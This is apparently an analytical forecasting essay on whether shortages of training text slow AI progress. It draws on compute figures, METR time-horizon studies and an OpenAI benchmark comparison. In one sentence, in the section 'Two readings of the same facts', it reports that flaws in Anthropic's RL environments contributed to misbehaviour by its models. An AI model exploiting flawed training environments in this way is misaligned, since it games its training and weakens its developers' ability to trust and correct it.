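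Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability, making the size of a training run a poor guide to the model's capability. Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but can't see their figures.

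This fits poorly with a forecast based on raw training compute, but not with one based on effective compute, which counts such gains as better software even if they came from better data. The disclosure therefore doesn't favour the compute-penalty treatment, even though Anthropic describes the gains as algorithmic.

The record suggests that most of these models weren't short of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs about 18 trillion tokens, a little over half of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. Few developers, if any, have yet needed several times more good text than they could get, so the record since 2022 doesn't cover the steep part of the penalty curve. Forecasters shouldn't conclude from it that compute would make up for a sixfold or sevenfold shortage of text.

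Sparse models may need more training data than dense ones. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that sparse models will use up natural text sooner, but he later lowered some of his estimates in a reply to backslashN. He had assumed that a model using one in eight of its parameters does best with about 120 training tokens per active parameter, and now thinks 60 is more likely. He also cut his estimate of the active parameters in the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion to 450 billion. Together, these changes lower the implied training data for those models from 78 trillion tokens to 27 trillion and the compute from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 7 × 10²⁵.

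Nesov adds that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the models, so the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He also suspects that one Opus model was trained partly on the output of Mythos 5. If so, the Opus model's total leaves out the compute and data used to train Mythos 5, and distillation causes the same problem for other estimates of efficiency.

Compute can also remain important when the total for each training run is low. Kaplan still describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This fits the prediction that developers would use more compute to make data. But no leading developer publishes how it divides its compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of it makes up for missing data.

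### Where progress has been fastest

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the clearest picture of progress on tasks that a program can score. The report says that AI systems are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. The updated chart adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

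The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

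Results are weaker where the work needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. It is still unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

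The next table compares two models from one developer and shows how uneven progress can be. The scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | +42.2 |
| SRE-Bench (working out how a compiled program functions) | 55.9% | 88.0% | +32.1 |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | +23.3 |
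| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced maths) | 83.0% | 97.6% | +14.6 |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.5% | 63.4% | +2.9 |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% | +1.9 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | +0.4 |

Every row compares the same two models, so the difference in training compute is the same in each. The gains are largest in computing, where programs can run a solution and check it, and smallest in health and the life sciences, where checking an answer often takes an expert or an experiment. The gains would probably be more even if data acted only as a uniform penalty on compute.

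AutomationBench also fits this explanation. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and scores on the benchmark more than doubled but are still low, as one would expect if developers have only recently started to build the relevant data.

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, a few points on one test may be harder to gain than 20 on another, and the company doesn't say what data it used for each skill. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to act in unfamiliar environments, and matched or beat people's efficiency on most levels. If models learn that efficiently in general, they will need less data for each new job. But ARC-AGI-3 uses digital environments that give feedback faster than most jobs do.

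Benchmarks also exaggerate the overall pace if they favour work that is easy to score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal data also have a selection problem, because employees choose which work to give an AI system and may give it the hardest parts. Even so, a gap this large suggests that forecasters shouldn't use progress on scored tasks to measure progress on work as a whole.

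### Two readings of the same facts

On one reading, the data limit did little to slow progress. Raschka holds that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention. Kaplan and McCandlish attribute the growth in capability mainly to algorithms. The best argument for this view is that a forecaster who ignored data in December 2024 and extended the trend in effective compute would have done better than one who expected a stall. Developers found a more productive use for their compute within months, and pretraining later sped up as well. Spending on reinforcement learning environments rose but apparently stayed small compared with spending on chips. For someone who only wants to forecast a date, it may not matter whether the improvement came from a new algorithm or a new dataset.

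The other reading is that progress continued because developers built a new kind of data. Forethought, which holds a moderate version of this view, argues that shortages of quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text on the web. New techniques such as reinforcement learning (RL) made up for the smaller gains. Dwarkesh Patel goes further and credits data with most of the improvement in models. Anthropic now runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心. Flaws in some of them contributed to recent misbehaviour by its models, so their quality affects the result as well as their number. Nobody could have predicted from a 2022 projection of chip production which environments developers would build, or when.

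Treating data limits as a compute penalty better explains how fast AI has improved overall, while treating them as a separate constraint better explains which skills improved. Through 2026, a shortage of ordinary text has had at most the effect of a modest compute penalty. A lack of data on particular kinds of work has been more like a separate constraint, which developers relaxed first in maths and programming. Extra compute helped, but only after somebody had provided a program, a simulator or a grader that could tell good work from bad.

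The evidence for that conclusion is still indirect. A developer could test it by training the same model twice with equal compute, once with its newest data and once without, and comparing the results on each skill. The leading companies probably run such experiments routinely, but they have a commercial reason to keep the results secret. Anthropic, for example, said it made redactions in METR's assessment because the information could speed up other developers.

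Larger training runs may test the limit on text more publicly. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov expects that run to start in January 2027 and use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 60 tokens per active parameter, it would need about 120 trillion tokens. Under Villalobos and colleagues' assumptions, the indexed web has roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct usable tokens, so this could be one of the first runs to need most of the good text available. If its loss falls about as much as expected from the extra compute, and the gains aren't confined to code, the case for treating the limit on text as a compute penalty will be much stronger.
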